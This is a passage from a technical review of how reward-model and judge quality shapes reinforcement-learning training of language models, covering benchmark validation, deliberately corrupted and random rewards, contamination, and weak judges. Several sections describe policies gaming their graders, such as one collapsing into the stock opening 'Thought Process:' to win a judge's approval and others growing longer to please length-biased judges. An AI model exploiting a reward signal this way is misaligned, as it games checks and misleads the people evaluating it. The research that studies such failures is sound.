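However, a reward model can have high agreement with people without being good at judging the quality of responses. A baseline called NaiveVerbosityModel, which apparently just prefers the longer response, had an accuracy of 59.8 percent, higher than that of three of the nine reward models, including OffsetBias, whose policy was among the best. On tests with verifiable answers, the baseline scored 0.46, slightly worse than guessing, while OffsetBias scored 0.64.

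A reward model's accuracy in its weakest categories of prompts predicted Arena Score better than its average accuracy did. When Frick and colleagues gave most weight to the categories in which each reward model did worst, the correlation between accuracy and Arena Score reached 0.80. They suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one area. This is plausible, but they compared many measures on only nine reward models, so the highest correlation is probably somewhat inflated by chance.

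Results can also differ between benchmarks. Five of the nine reward models are among the top scorers on the benchmark by Liu and colleagues. InternLM2-7B-Reward scored lowest of the five, at 67.1 percent, but produced the best policy. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B scored highest, at 70.1 percent, but its policy was no better than the starting one.

### Ignoring harmless mistakes

Shang and colleagues tried to improve the accuracy measure itself. Ordinary accuracy counts a comparison as correct if the preferred response y⁺ gets a higher score than every rejected response y⁻. Their *harm-aware accuracy* also counts it as correct if every rejected response scores below r̄(x), the policy's average score on that prompt:

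highest r(x, y⁻) < max{r(x, y⁺), r̄(x)}

Suppose a reward model gives the policy's responses an average score of 0.5 and the preferred response a score of 0.1. Giving the rejected response 0.3 is a mistake by the ordinary measure but not by the harm-aware one, because policy-gradient training generally makes responses with below-average scores less likely. Giving it 0.7 is a mistake by both measures.

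Calculating the average requires samples from the policy, so the same reward model can have different harm-aware accuracies for different policies. Sampling takes little compute compared with training, and a developer can reuse the samples for every reward model.

Choosing among the 13 reward models by this measure usually lost less of the possible gain than choosing by ordinary accuracy. But the measure's rank correlation with the gain in ground-truth reward stayed below 0.4 for all four policies, and some correlations in the study were negative. Shang and colleagues also tried giving more weight to comparisons between responses that the policy was likely to produce, but this did not consistently help.

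The measure can also be too lenient. A reward model that scores all the test responses below the policy's average gets full marks even if it ranks them backward. This could happen if the reward model gives higher scores to text from its own base model, the policy was trained from that same base model, and the test responses come from other sources.

Accuracy on *RewardBench 2* predicted the trained model's quality much less well than accuracy on prompts from the policy's own training set. A general benchmark may cover few of the situations that arise in training. Even with suitable prompts, rankings don't show how much better one response is than another, and Shang and colleagues suspect that this limits any measure based on rankings alone.

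### Validation with very few reward models

Other benchmarks rest on much smaller validation studies. Liu and colleagues compared four reward models with the policies trained on them using PPO. They report a correlation of 0.55 (p = 0.07) for their benchmark, compared with 0.21 for the original RewardBench. Those figures fit a sample of 12, which suggests that they counted each reward model three times, for math, programming and safety. Three results from one reward model are not independent, so the evidence is weaker than the p-value implies.

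*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reward models can recognize what a particular user wants. Each test pair has two responses of good general quality, but only one meets the user's criteria. The best judge, Gemini-3-Flash, chose correctly on at most 76 percent of pairs in any subject area. The researchers then used six ordinary reward models for best-of-16 sampling and PPO with a 0.5-billion-parameter policy.

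Ma and colleagues' benchmark has a rank correlation with the results of only 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO, although they conclude that it predicts them strongly. With six reward models, a random ordering would reach 0.37 or more about one time in four. They also report a score of 0.93 for PPO on NDCG, which gives most weight to the top of the ranking. But a rival benchmark with a rank correlation of 0.03 scored 0.66 on the same measure, so 0.93 is less impressive than it looks.

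The benchmark paper argues that its rankings are reliable because each reward model was tested on roughly a thousand pairs per subject area. Testing on that many pairs makes the measurement of each model's accuracy more precise, but it does not increase the number of models compared. The benchmark also had an advantage over its rivals because the same user criteria determined both its labels and the grades of the trained policies.

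### Accurate verdicts for the wrong reasons

A judge that writes out its reasoning can choose the right response for a bad reason. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a judge that prefers a comforting reply because it contains bullet points. The verdict is correct, but a policy trained with this judge may learn to write more bullet points.

In one comparison, two reward models that give reasons for their verdicts, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, scored within 0.6 points of each other on each of three benchmarks. An 8-billion-parameter policy improved when trained with Qwen3-14B but got worse with RRM-32B, although its reward rose in both cases. On one of the benchmarks, 40 percent of Qwen3-14B's correct verdicts and 59 percent of RRM-32B's came with reasons that didn't match the reference explanations. Gemini-3-Pro wrote those explanations and judged whether the reasons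 matched them. Qwen3-14B belongs to the same model series as the policy, so a shared base may have contributed to its success.

Across seven judges, ordinary accuracy correlated with the quality of the trained policies at only 0.22 to 0.38. A stricter score, which requires both the right verdict and a matching reason, correlated at 0.92 to 0.96. But one judge, RRM-32B, seems to account for most of this difference. Without it, the published scores give correlations of 0.65 to 0.81 for ordinary accuracy and 0.81 to 0.92 for the stricter score.

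A comparison between two 8-billion-parameter judges is more convincing because both had the same base model and training data. Lai and colleagues rewarded one for correct verdicts and the other only for correct verdicts with sound reasons. The judges were almost equally accurate on *RewardBench 2*, at 89.2 and 89.8 percent, but the policies trained with them averaged 57.6 and 59.7. An untrained judge was only 82.7 percent accurate, but its policy averaged 58.1. Training for correct verdicts alone therefore raised the judge's accuracy by 6.5 points without improving the policy.

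A judge that writes out its reasons does not always train a better policy. In the storytelling experiments by Raychev and colleagues, judges that wrote out reasons before their verdict were more accurate at every size than those that gave only a verdict. Yet the verdict-only judges produced higher-rated policies in seven of eight matched comparisons. Some reasoning judges taken from the middle of their own training also produced better policies than later, more accurate versions.

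The accuracy tests used stories written by people, but the judges had to compare stories written by a changing policy. The two kinds of judge were also trained by different methods, so reasoning itself may not have caused the reversal. The reversal may not reflect what human readers would prefer either, because the ratings came from a learned evaluator and another judge did not clearly confirm its preference.

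### What correlations across public models cannot show

Public reward models differ in size, base model, training data and method at the same time, so a high benchmark score could predict good policies only because skilled developers tend to choose all of these well. That correlation would not show that raising a particular reward model's score improves the policies trained with it.

Reward models from one developer also tend to resemble each other, so a study may contain fewer independent cases than reward models. In Frick and colleagues' results, leaving out the two Athene models lowers the correlation between accuracy and Arena Score from 0.71 to 0.28.

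Developers may also have tuned public reward models to well-known benchmarks. *RewardBench 2* reports that scores on the old and new versions of the benchmark agreed less closely for outside reward models than for those the researchers had trained. The researchers saw this as a possible sign of tuning to the old version.

For PPO, RewardBench 2 recommends copying the recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of using the finished model. A developer would apply the same training data and settings to the language model that PPO will train. The new reward model may score lower on the benchmark, as the Tülu-based ones did, and still produce a better policy.

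## Training on deliberately corrupted or random rewards

Corrupting a correct reward by a known amount and retraining the same policy tests the effect of reward quality more cleanly than comparing public reward models. In several such experiments, policies performed only slightly worse when a fifth of the labels or rewards were randomly wrong, but much worse when nearly half were. Some policies also improve when the reward is completely random, so a higher score after training doesn't always come from the information in the reward.

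### Flipped preference labels

In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) corrupted preference labels before DPO training. They grouped eight responses to each prompt, written by a policy with 770 million parameters, into four pairs. An 11-billion-parameter gold model labeled the pairs, and the researchers made a chosen share of the labels wrong. After training, they measured how often the gold model preferred the trained policy's response to the starting policy's, in summarization and in dialogue.

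When up to 30 percent of the labels were wrong, each additional 10 percentage points of wrong labels lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40 percent, another 10 points could lower it by 20 to 30 points. The trained policy still won more than half of the comparisons with 45 percent of the labels wrong, but fewer than half with 50 percent. The researchers estimate that 20 to 40 percent of the preferences used in practice are wrong, so ordinary data may be close to the error rate at which the win rate starts to fall quickly.

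The DPO loss may explain the curve's shape. Suppose the starting policy gives a good and a bad response equally often, and a fraction n of the labels favor the bad one. The loss is lowest when the odds in favor of the good response are ((1 − n)/n)^(1/β). The table uses β = 0.5, as the researchers did.

| Wrong labels | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 45% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good response after training | 100% | 99% | 94% | 84% | 69% | 60% | 50% |

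Going from 10 to 20 percent noise costs 5 points here, and going from 40 to 50 percent costs 19.

Gao, Alon and Metzler compared uniformly random label flips with two kinds of noise that mostly affect pairs of similar quality. The results did not differ significantly at the same noise rate, which is a little surprising, since mistakes on close pairs should do less harm. The win rate may not reflect the difference, because a narrow win counts as much as a wide one. A stronger KL penalty generally did not reduce the damage, but discarding low-confidence labels helped with some kinds of noise.

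### Flipped rewards in math and programming

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, trained Qwen2.5-7B with PPO on 57,000 math problems, giving a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. For a random share of the problems, they swapped these values for every answer the policy gave. The policy started at about 5 percent on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. It peaked at 75.85 percent with correct rewards and at 72.02 percent with rewards flipped on 40 percent of the training problems. With 50 percent flipped, the reward carried no information and training collapsed.

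Most of the 71-point gain did not depend on checking answers, so the 3.8-point loss from flipped rewards matters more than it first appears. In another run, the researchers rewarded the policy only for using phrases typical of careful reasoning, such as "first, I need to". Its score peaked at 70.21 percent, then declined as its reasoning grew too long to finish. Training with correct rewards scored 5.6 points above that peak, and training with 40 percent of rewards flipped scored 1.8 points above it. By this measure, the flips removed about two-thirds of the benefit of checking answers.

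Other models tolerate less noise. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, reports that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed in the same experiment with only 30 percent of the rewards flipped. It also describes experiments by El Mansouri and colleagues in which random flips lowered performance by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending heavily on the model.

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on 374 short Python problems and scored each response by the share of three tests that it passed. They added noise by reversing every test result for some groups of responses, with three to six runs for most noise levels. The average score on 90 held-out problems was 89.0 with correct rewards. It stayed within 1 point of that up to 20 percent noise, was 2.0 points lower at 30 percent, and dropped substantially from 40 percent.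 These figures are uncertain. At 20 percent noise, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

The pattern of the errors mattered as well as their number. The table shows the best score for each of four kinds of noise at 10 percent. Several entries come from only one or two runs.

| Test results reversed together | Qwen3-8B | GLM4-9B |
|---|---|---|
| None (correct rewards) | 90.0 | 90.5 |
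| All tests for all responses to a problem | 89.1 | 90.0 |
| One test for all responses to a problem | 89.3 | 89.1 |
| All tests for one response | 86.4 | 86.6 |
| Each result separately | 85.4 | 87.5 |

Reversing the rewards for a whole group flips the sign of every GRPO advantage. If this happens to a share p of the groups, the average update is the correct one multiplied by 1 − 2p, leaving aside clipping and penalties for bad formatting. Errors in single rewards can also create differences between responses that deserve the same reward. When all eight responses in a group are right, correct rewards produce no update, and neither does reversing all eight. But if the checker wrongly rejects one of them, GRPO gives that response an advantage of −2.65 and makes a right answer less likely. With 10 percent noise, at least one such rejection occurs in 57 percent of these groups.

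Lv and colleagues flipped whole questions because they expected single flips to have little effect. In these GRPO runs, single flips did more damage.

The type of error matters too. Gupta and Joshi compare results from Rad and colleagues, whose programming policy scored 20.8 with correct rewards. When the checker's signal was at 30 percent of full strength (J = 0.3), the policy scored 16.0 with mostly false negatives and 14.6 with mostly false positives.

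### Rewards unrelated to the right answer

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found a policy that improved greatly when trained on random rewards, even though a policy should learn nothing from them. A reward with half its values flipped is random in the same way. The study used GRPO with several kinds of reward to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which initially scored 49.4 percent on MATH-500.

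| Reward | Responses that earn a point | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | Those with the right answer | 29.1 points |
| Majority vote | Those matching the model's most common answer before training | 27.1 |
| Wrong labels | Those matching a wrong answer that the model often gave | 24.1 |
| Random | A random half | 21.4 |
| Format | Those with an answer in the required box | 13.8 |

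The result did not carry over to most other models. OLMo2-7B improved significantly only with correct labels, and wrong or random rewards did little for Llama models or made them worse. Even Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose relative of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, showed clear improvement only with the non-random rewards, which fits the collapse that Lv and colleagues saw when 50 percent of rewards were flipped. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the models, correct labels helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B clearly more than the other rewards, which changed its score by −0.4 to 4.5 points.

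Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) replicated this contrast between models in *Reasoning or Memorization?*. Random rewards and wrong labels raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500, but either had little effect on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score or lowered it.

### Why a random reward can raise a score

GRPO subtracts each group's average, so random rewards raise and lower the probability of any response equally often. Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to *clipping*, the rule that limits how much one round of updates can change a token's probability. With a limit of 20 percent, a token's probability can rise from 0.85 to 1, but from 0.02 only to 0.024. The random changes no longer cancel out, and the policy shifts toward the behaviors it already produces most often.

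Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code as part of its reasoning in 65 percent of its answers, without running the code. Those answers were right 60.9 percent of the time, compared with 28.0 percent for the others. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to 95.6 percent. If both accuracies had stayed the same, this shift would have added about 10 points to overall accuracy, roughly half of the observed gain. Forcing every response to begin with a sentence about using Python added 15.0 points without any training. The same sentence lowered the scores of the Llama and OLMo2 models.

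When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off, random rewards no longer gave a reliable gain, though accuracy in individual runs still rose or fell by chance. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute that the bias from clipping explains the gain. They calculate that this bias is too small to be a useful learning signal, and argue that clipping mainly makes the policy's output less varied, which does not by itself improve accuracy. They also report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models, so the effect may not be limited to Qwen's math models.

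Wu and colleagues suspect that Qwen2.5 was trained on problems from MATH-500. They gave models the first 60 percent of each problem in that test. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6 percent of the problems word for word and gave the right answer to 53.6 percent without the rest of the question. Llama-3.1-8B completed 3.8 percent and answered 2.4 percent correctly. Qwen completed none of the problems in a benchmark released after Qwen2.5. They then generated new arithmetic problems and trained Qwen on those. Correct rewards steadily improved the model, random rewards gave no reliable gain, and inverted rewards quickly made it worse.

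This is strong evidence of contamination, but the new test also changed the task. A better reasoning style may help less on long arithmetic expressions than on competition problems, so memorization may not explain the whole gain on MATH-500. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) locates layers of the network that seem to switch it from reasoning to recall. However, it treats questions that go from wrong to right during training as leaked, although a change in style or format could also have corrected the answers.

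Researchers also dispute the starting scores. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, and found that most reported much lower scores for the untrained models than official or standardized evaluations did. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored worse than the properly measured untrained model. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's official chat template, the standard text placed around a question, sharply lowered the base model's score. Much of the apparent improvement from training only brought the model back to its score without the template.

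*Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up post by Shao's group, reports that an irrelevant prompt improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4 percent. If this means percentage points, the prompt helped almost as much as training on random rewards did. Prompt choice may also have affected the starting score in the experiment by Lv and colleagues. They measured Qwen2.5-7B at about 5 percent before training, while Shao and colleagues measured it at 41.6 percent with a different prompt.

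Gupta and Joshi consider the cause of the gains unresolved. The explanations are partly compatible, because memorized answers, a habit of writing code and the ability to follow a format were all present before training. The revised abstract of *Spurious Rewards* (February 2026) acknowledges that large gains from random rewards need not reflect a real improvement in capability. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) uses random-reward training to test what a model already knows.

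### Wrong labels and other repeated errors

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, inspected 20 of the labels that Shao and colleagues had used as wrong answers and found that 8 were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, and some answers were written differently from the reference. A more thorough check removed 16.4 percent of the dataset.

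After training on the remaining labels, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than with correct labels, and no better than with the format reward. It still beat the starting policy when each had one attempt per problem, but solved fewer problems when each had several. Zhu and Kang conclude that earlier claims of robustness to noise are invalid. Their correction weakens the result for wrong labels, but it can't explain the gain from rewards assigned by coin toss, which used no labels.

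In one study, training on random whole numbers as labels lowered the policy's scores to 6.7 to 27.8 points below where they started. Unlike a coin-toss reward, which favors no answer, random labels give nearly all the rewards to wrong answers, because a right answer almost never matches a random number.

A given percentage of wrong labels also differs from the same percentage of flipped rewards, because a flip rewards every wrong answer to a question, while a wrong label rewards only the one wrong answer that matches it. With half of the labels wrong, GRPO ended only a little over 3 points below its result with correct labels, whereas training collapsed for Lv and colleagues when half of the rewards were flipped. The danger point near 50 percent therefore applies to random flips, not to errors in an answer key.

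Errors in real data can still reduce a model's accuracy. Zhu and Kang reviewed 600 training examples for translating questions into database queries, found mistakes in 62 percent of them, and corrected them. Across five models, training on the original examples gave 5 to 12 percent lower accuracy than training on the corrected ones.

Training with language-model judges can also cause collapses like those that Egashira and colleagues caused with planted faults. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge that accepted stock openings. The policy trained with it eventually produced just the words "Thought Process:" in 94 percent of its outputs. With another judge, 5 of 10 runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers. But in Egashira and colleagues' experiments, the policy did not exploit a planted error that occurred only half the time when its trigger appeared.

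### Learned preference scores

A reward model trained on preferences also repeats its errors, so its accuracy does not translate directly into a flip rate. Lv and colleagues tested this with open-ended questions by training Qwen2.5-7B separately with three versions of one reward model, which were 85, 75 and 65 percent accurate. GPT-4o then compared the policies' responses to 200 questions.

Counting wins minus losses, the policy trained with the 85 percent model beat the one trained with the 75 percent model by 4 points and the one trained with the 65 percent model by 25 points. With 200 questions, the sampling error could be as large as 14 points either way, so the 4-point lead could be chance, or the true advantage could be moderate. The variance of the reward models' scores also fell with their accuracy, from 0.194 to 0.116 to 0.067, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of accuracy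 from that of variance.

Adding a small bonus for reasoning phrases when the score was low cut the 25-point gap to 8 points, even though the bonus did not depend on the quality of the final response. Some of the apparent harm from a weak reward model therefore came from a failure to bring out a reasoning style, which a very simple rule could largely correct.

### A random-reward control

If a policy also improves with random rewards, beating the starting policy does not show that the reward model contributed anything. Shao and colleagues therefore recommend random and format rewards as baselines, and Gupta and Joshi include both in their proposed standards for reporting results. In the original experiment, correct labels raised the MATH-500 score by 29.1 points, 7.7 more than random rewards did and 15.3 more than the format reward did.

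The control run should match the real run in everything except the information in the scores. For a learned reward model, a developer could shuffle the scores among the responses to each prompt, which preserves their spread but breaks the link with quality. For DPO, the equivalent is to choose the preferred response at random. In the experiment by Gao, Alon and Metzler, random labels made the policy slightly worse than its starting point, so the gains with better labels probably came from the labels.

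One control run with random rewards is not enough, because such rewards can raise or lower a score by chance. The result also needs checking on more than one model family. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model. With a Llama policy, the control may end below the starting score, in which case a reward model that keeps the score steady has done better than random rewards.

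Comparing two reward models directly avoids part of the problem, because both policies get whatever gain training would produce even with random rewards. But this shared gain can make a weak reward model look closer to a strong one than it is. In the Tülu 2 experiment by Ivison and colleagues, the policy's score rose from 56.8 to 62.2 with the small reward model and to 62.8 with the large one, so the small model achieved 90 percent of the large model's gain. Its share of the remaining gain would be 80 percent if random rewards had raised the score to 59.8, but only 40 percent if they had raised it to 61.8.

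## Weak reward models and weak judges against strong baselines

A weak judge can clearly improve a good starting policy. In a few experiments, weak judges or weak labels also matched supervision from humans or much larger models. But when researchers replaced a small judge with a larger one and kept the rest of the training nearly the same, the larger one usually produced a better policy. Some reported wins also depended heavily on the training algorithm or on extra information that the weak judge had.

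### A small judge for much larger policies

PairRM, a judge with 0.4 billion parameters, reads two responses together and estimates the probability that the first is better. *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) used it to train Mistral-7B-Instruct, a policy more than 17 times its size. In each of three rounds, the policy wrote five responses to each of about 20,000 prompts. PairRM compared the responses to each prompt, and the researchers trained the policy on those with the highest and lowest average scores.

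Their algorithm, SPPO, fits the policy to this equation by least squares:

log(π_new(y|x) / π_old(y|x)) = η · (P(y beats π_old) − ½)

P is the estimated probability that response y beats a response from the previous version of the policy, and η sets the size of the change. Responses that usually win become more likely, and those that usually lose become less likely. DPO only widens the gap between the two responses' probabilities, so the better response may not become more likely.

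The baseline here is the starting policy, which was already instruction-tuned. Its length-controlled win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 17.1 to 28.5 percent. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the policy, the win rate rose from 22.9 to 38.8 percent, above the 34.4 percent that the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 scored.

SPPO also beat DPO, but that win says nothing about the judge, because the DPO policies learned from PairRM too. *SimPO* (2024) offers a further comparison with the same judge and the same starting policy. The SimPO algorithm is a variant of DPO that uses the average log-probability per token, drops the comparison with the starting policy, and requires the better response to lead by a margin γ:

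loss = −log σ((β/|y⁺|) log π(y⁺|x) − (β/|y⁻|) log π(y⁻|x) − γ)

Here |y| is the length of a response in tokens. The table shows the results for Mistral-7B-Instruct.

| How the researchers used PairRM | Win rate, corrected for length | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all (starting policy) | 17.1% | 1,676 |
| Best-of-16, no training | 22.5% | 1,529 |
| Three rounds of DPO, run by Wu and colleagues | 22.3% | 2,189 |
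| Three rounds of DPO, run by the company Snorkel AI | 26.4% | 2,736 |
| One round of DPO, run for *SimPO* | 26.8% | 1,808 |
| Three rounds of SPPO | 28.5% | 2,163 |
| One round of SimPO | 32.1% | 2,193 |

With the same judge, the choice of algorithm and settings changed the result by almost 10 points. Wu and colleagues probably under-tuned their own DPO baseline, since one round of DPO elsewhere did better than their three.

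PairRM also favors long responses. When it judged the finished policies, it preferred those trained with IPO to those trained with SPPO in the last round. On AlpacaEval 2, the IPO policy's length-corrected win rate was only 20.1 percent, and its responses averaged 2,760 characters. The bias affected SPPO as well. Estimating each response's win probability from five responses instead of two raised the uncorrected win rate from 28.2 to 31.0 percent, but the corrected one only from 28.3 to 28.5 percent, so the additional comparisons mostly made the responses longer.

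On other benchmarks, the policy's score rose from 12.6 to 23.3 on Arena-Hard, but only from 65.7 to 66.4 on average across six tests of knowledge and reasoning. Selecting the best of 16 responses with PairRM still added 3.6 points after training, so PairRM's scores still tracked quality among the trained policy's responses, and three rounds of training had apparently not caused over-optimization.

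### Why a small judge can be accurate enough

PairRM is small, but according to Wu and colleagues, it performs about as well on benchmarks as UltraRM, a reward model with 13 billion parameters. Comparing responses directly may also help, because the judge doesn't have to place every response on a single scale. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) found that a model of general preferences led to higher win rates than a Bradley-Terry reward model under the same settings.

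The choice of pairs helps too. The best and worst of five responses usually differ more than two random responses do, which makes them easier to rank. With the normally distributed noise assumed earlier, a judge's accuracy improves as follows:

| | | | |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on two random responses | 60% | 70% | 80% |
| Accuracy on the responses it scored best and worst of five | 70% | 86% | 96% |

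This calculation does not cover a systematic preference, such as PairRM's preference for long responses. With such a preference, choosing the two extremes also selects pairs with a large difference in length, so training pushes the policy more strongly toward long responses.

### A larger judge on the same prompts

*SimPO* also tested a larger judge, ArmoRM, which has 8 billion parameters. With both judges, the policy was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which generated five responses to each UltraFeedback prompt. The baseline here is the policy trained with ArmoRM.

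| Training algorithm | AlpacaEval 2, PairRM | AlpacaEval 2, ArmoRM | Arena-Hard, PairRM | Arena-Hard, ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 26.0 | 26.0 | 22.3 | 22.3 |
| SimPO | 44.7 | 53.7 | 33.8 | 36.5 |
| DPO | 40.3 | 48.2 | 32.6 | 35.2 |
| IPO | 35.6 | 46.8 | 30.5 | 36.6 |

Fine-tuning with PairRM, the smaller and weaker judge, achieved 46 to 68 percent of the gain from ArmoRM on AlpacaEval 2 and 57 to 81 percent on Arena-Hard. ArmoRM did better with all nine algorithms tested, by 1.0 to 11.2 points on AlpacaEval 2. However, SimPO with PairRM beat five of the other eight algorithms with ArmoRM. A developer could therefore lose more by choosing a poor algorithm than by choosing a small judge.

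When the researchers switched to ArmoRM, they also raised β in the SimPO runs from at most 2.5 to 10 and γ from at most 1.6 to 3. These changes are unlikely to explain the whole difference, since the other eight algorithms also improved with ArmoRM.

The learning rate mattered about as much as the judge. In a later test, halving it lowered the SimPO policy's score on AlpacaEval 2 from 53.7 to 44.6, almost the same as its score with PairRM. But at the lower rate the policy kept nearly all of its math ability, answering 77.0 percent of grade-school math problems correctly, compared with 57.4 percent at the higher rate and 78.5 percent before training.

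Both judges led to large losses in math at the higher rate, which chat benchmarks alone would not have shown. In a different version of the same test, the starting policy scored 68.7, the SimPO policy trained with PairRM scored 50.7, and the one trained with ArmoRM scored 55.7.

ArmoRM's results are more mixed when humans vote. It barely improved a Llama policy in the Chatbot Arena experiment by Frick and colleagues. Gemma-2-9B, however, rose from 36th to 25th place on the same site after SimPO training with ArmoRM. AlpacaEval 2 uses GPT-4 Turbo as its judge, so part of ArmoRM's lead there could come from the two models favoring the same kinds of responses.

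### Small specialists

Pan's tiny reward models came close to a 70-billion-parameter model partly because each handled only one domain. The table shows their accuracy on RewardBench.

| Reward model | Chat | Reasoning | Safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three specialists, 400 million parameters each | 78.8 | 91.2 | 89.3 | 86.4 |
| One general model, 400 million parameters | 71.0 | 76.7 | 79.2 | 75.6 |
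| Llama3-SteerLM-RM, 70 billion parameters | 89.7 | 90.6 | 92.8 | 91.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted as a judge | 93.0 | 84.7 | 81.6 | 86.4 |

Combining the three domains in one small model lowered the score by 11 points, and averaging the specialists' weights did not produce a good general model either. Pan's models also had an advantage because they were given both responses at once, while the official test scores each response separately. Pan did not train a policy with these models.

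da Silva, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Weak Reward Model Transforms Generative Models into Robust Causal Event Extraction Systems*, did train policies with a small specialist. The task was to extract a cause and its effect from a text, mostly financial news and reports. The reward model, a very small version of the DeBERTa network, judged whether each extraction was valid, and PPO trained the policy on its scores.

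To need fewer human labels, the researchers trained a first version of the reward model on part of the human labels and used it to label the remaining examples. For each class, they kept the 75 percent of new labels that this version was most confident about, then trained a second version on these and the human labels.

| Reward model used for training | Extractions judged valid | Exact matches with the reference |
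|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 64.4% | 54.1% |
| All human labels | 68.3% | 55.6% |
| 30% of human labels, plus machine labels | 68.4% | 55.7% |
| 50% of human labels, plus machine labels | 68.9% | 55.8% |
| 80% of human labels, plus machine labels | 67.4% | 55.8% |

The reward model trained on all the labels also produced the scores in the middle column, so it graded the policy that was trained on its own scores. This probably exaggerates the improvement over SFT. On exact matches, which don't depend on the reward model, the gain is only about 1.5 points. But this should also have favored the policy trained with all the labels, and the policies trained with fewer labels still did about as well. With about 2,400 test examples, the differences among the four trained policies are small enough to be due to chance.

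This reward model was weak only in that it had few labels. It was also given the reference answer for every text, which made its task much easier. The full version agreed with people on 94 percent of one model's extractions, while a version without the reference agreed on 65 percent. The result therefore applies to tasks where a developer already has reference answers, not to open-ended conversation.

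### A 125-million-parameter labeler against human labels

Tao and Li (2024), in *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, compared preference labels from a tiny model with labels from people. They trained OPT-125M, a language model with 125 million parameters, on part of Anthropic's public dataset of human preferences, then used it to choose the better response in each of the remaining pairs. They trained policies on those choices with DPO, and trained otherwise identical policies on the original human labels.

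For policies of 1.3 to 13 billion parameters, the weak labels led to gold rewards about as high as those from human labels, or higher. When GPT-4 compared the two kinds of policy on 100 prompts, each won about half the time, with a margin of error of about 10 points.

The labeler agreed with people on only 60.6 percent of pairs. Its mistakes did little harm because they were mostly on pairs of similar quality, as the average gold rewards show:

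| Pairs | Share of the data | Human choice minus rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| Labeler and humans agreed | 60.6% | 2.27 |
| Labeler and humans disagreed | 39.4% | 0.36 |

Across all pairs, the responses people chose were better than the ones they rejected by an average of 1.52. The labeler's choices were better by 1.23, or 81 percent as much. If the labeler had disagreed with people just as often but at random, the difference would have been only 0.32. Where the two disagreed, the gold model scored the labeler's choice higher 44 percent of the time, so some of the labeler's apparent mistakes were probably errors by people.

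In one such case, a user asked which vegetables offer the most health benefits. The labeler chose a reply that named kale and broccoli, while the human preferred one that asked the user to clarify the question. The gold model scored the first reply 6.82 and the second 3.25.

However, much of the policies' improvement did not require correct labels. Tao and Li trained one policy only on the pairs where the labeler disagreed with people, and its gold reward still rose by 1.79, compared with 2.61 for training on all the labeler's choices. Both gains are measured from a pretrained model with no fine-tuning, and training began with SFT on the chosen responses, so a large part of the gain could come from learning to write like the responses in the dataset rather than from the preferences. The random-label control described earlier would help separate these two effects.

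The same problem affects the comparison of different labelers. For a 1.3-billion-parameter policy, labelers with 125 million, 1.3 billion and 8 billion parameters led to nearly equal results. If most of the gain came from imitating the responses, the choice of labeler could make little difference. OPT-125M also did better than GPT-4 as a labeler, but this is evidence for task-specific training more than for small size, because OPT-125M had learned from human labels in the same dataset, while GPT-4 had only a prompt.

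### Learning from two weak responses

A developer can sometimes label preference pairs without a judge. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) paired responses from a small model with responses from an even smaller one and always labeled the larger model's response as better. They then used these pairs to train Tülu 3 8B SFT with DPO.

The official Tülu 3 model was a demanding baseline. It started from the same policy and the same prompts, but it learned from the responses of much larger models, with GPT-4o choosing among them. The table shows the average score on eleven benchmarks.

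| Preference pairs used for DPO | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 |
| The same Qwen 3B and 1.5B responses, labeled by GPT-4o | 62.9 |
| Official Tülu 3 pairs, labeled by GPT-4o | 63.0 |

The best weak pairs matched the official ones, and generating their responses took about 6 percent as much computation. Replacing the size rule with GPT-4o's labels, which agreed with it on 80.5 percent of pairs, did not improve the average. The same recipe also raised the average of another policy, OLMo 2 7B SFT, from 50.0 to 55.0, while that model's official pairs raised it to 54.8.

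The Qwen 3B model averaged 57.5, about the same as the policy, but scored higher than the policy on seven of the eleven benchmarks. On MATH, for example, it scored 63.1 and the policy 31.2. Training raised the policy's score by an average of 8.1 points on those seven benchmarks and by 2.6 points on the four where Qwen was weaker. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the policy learning skills that Qwen already had.

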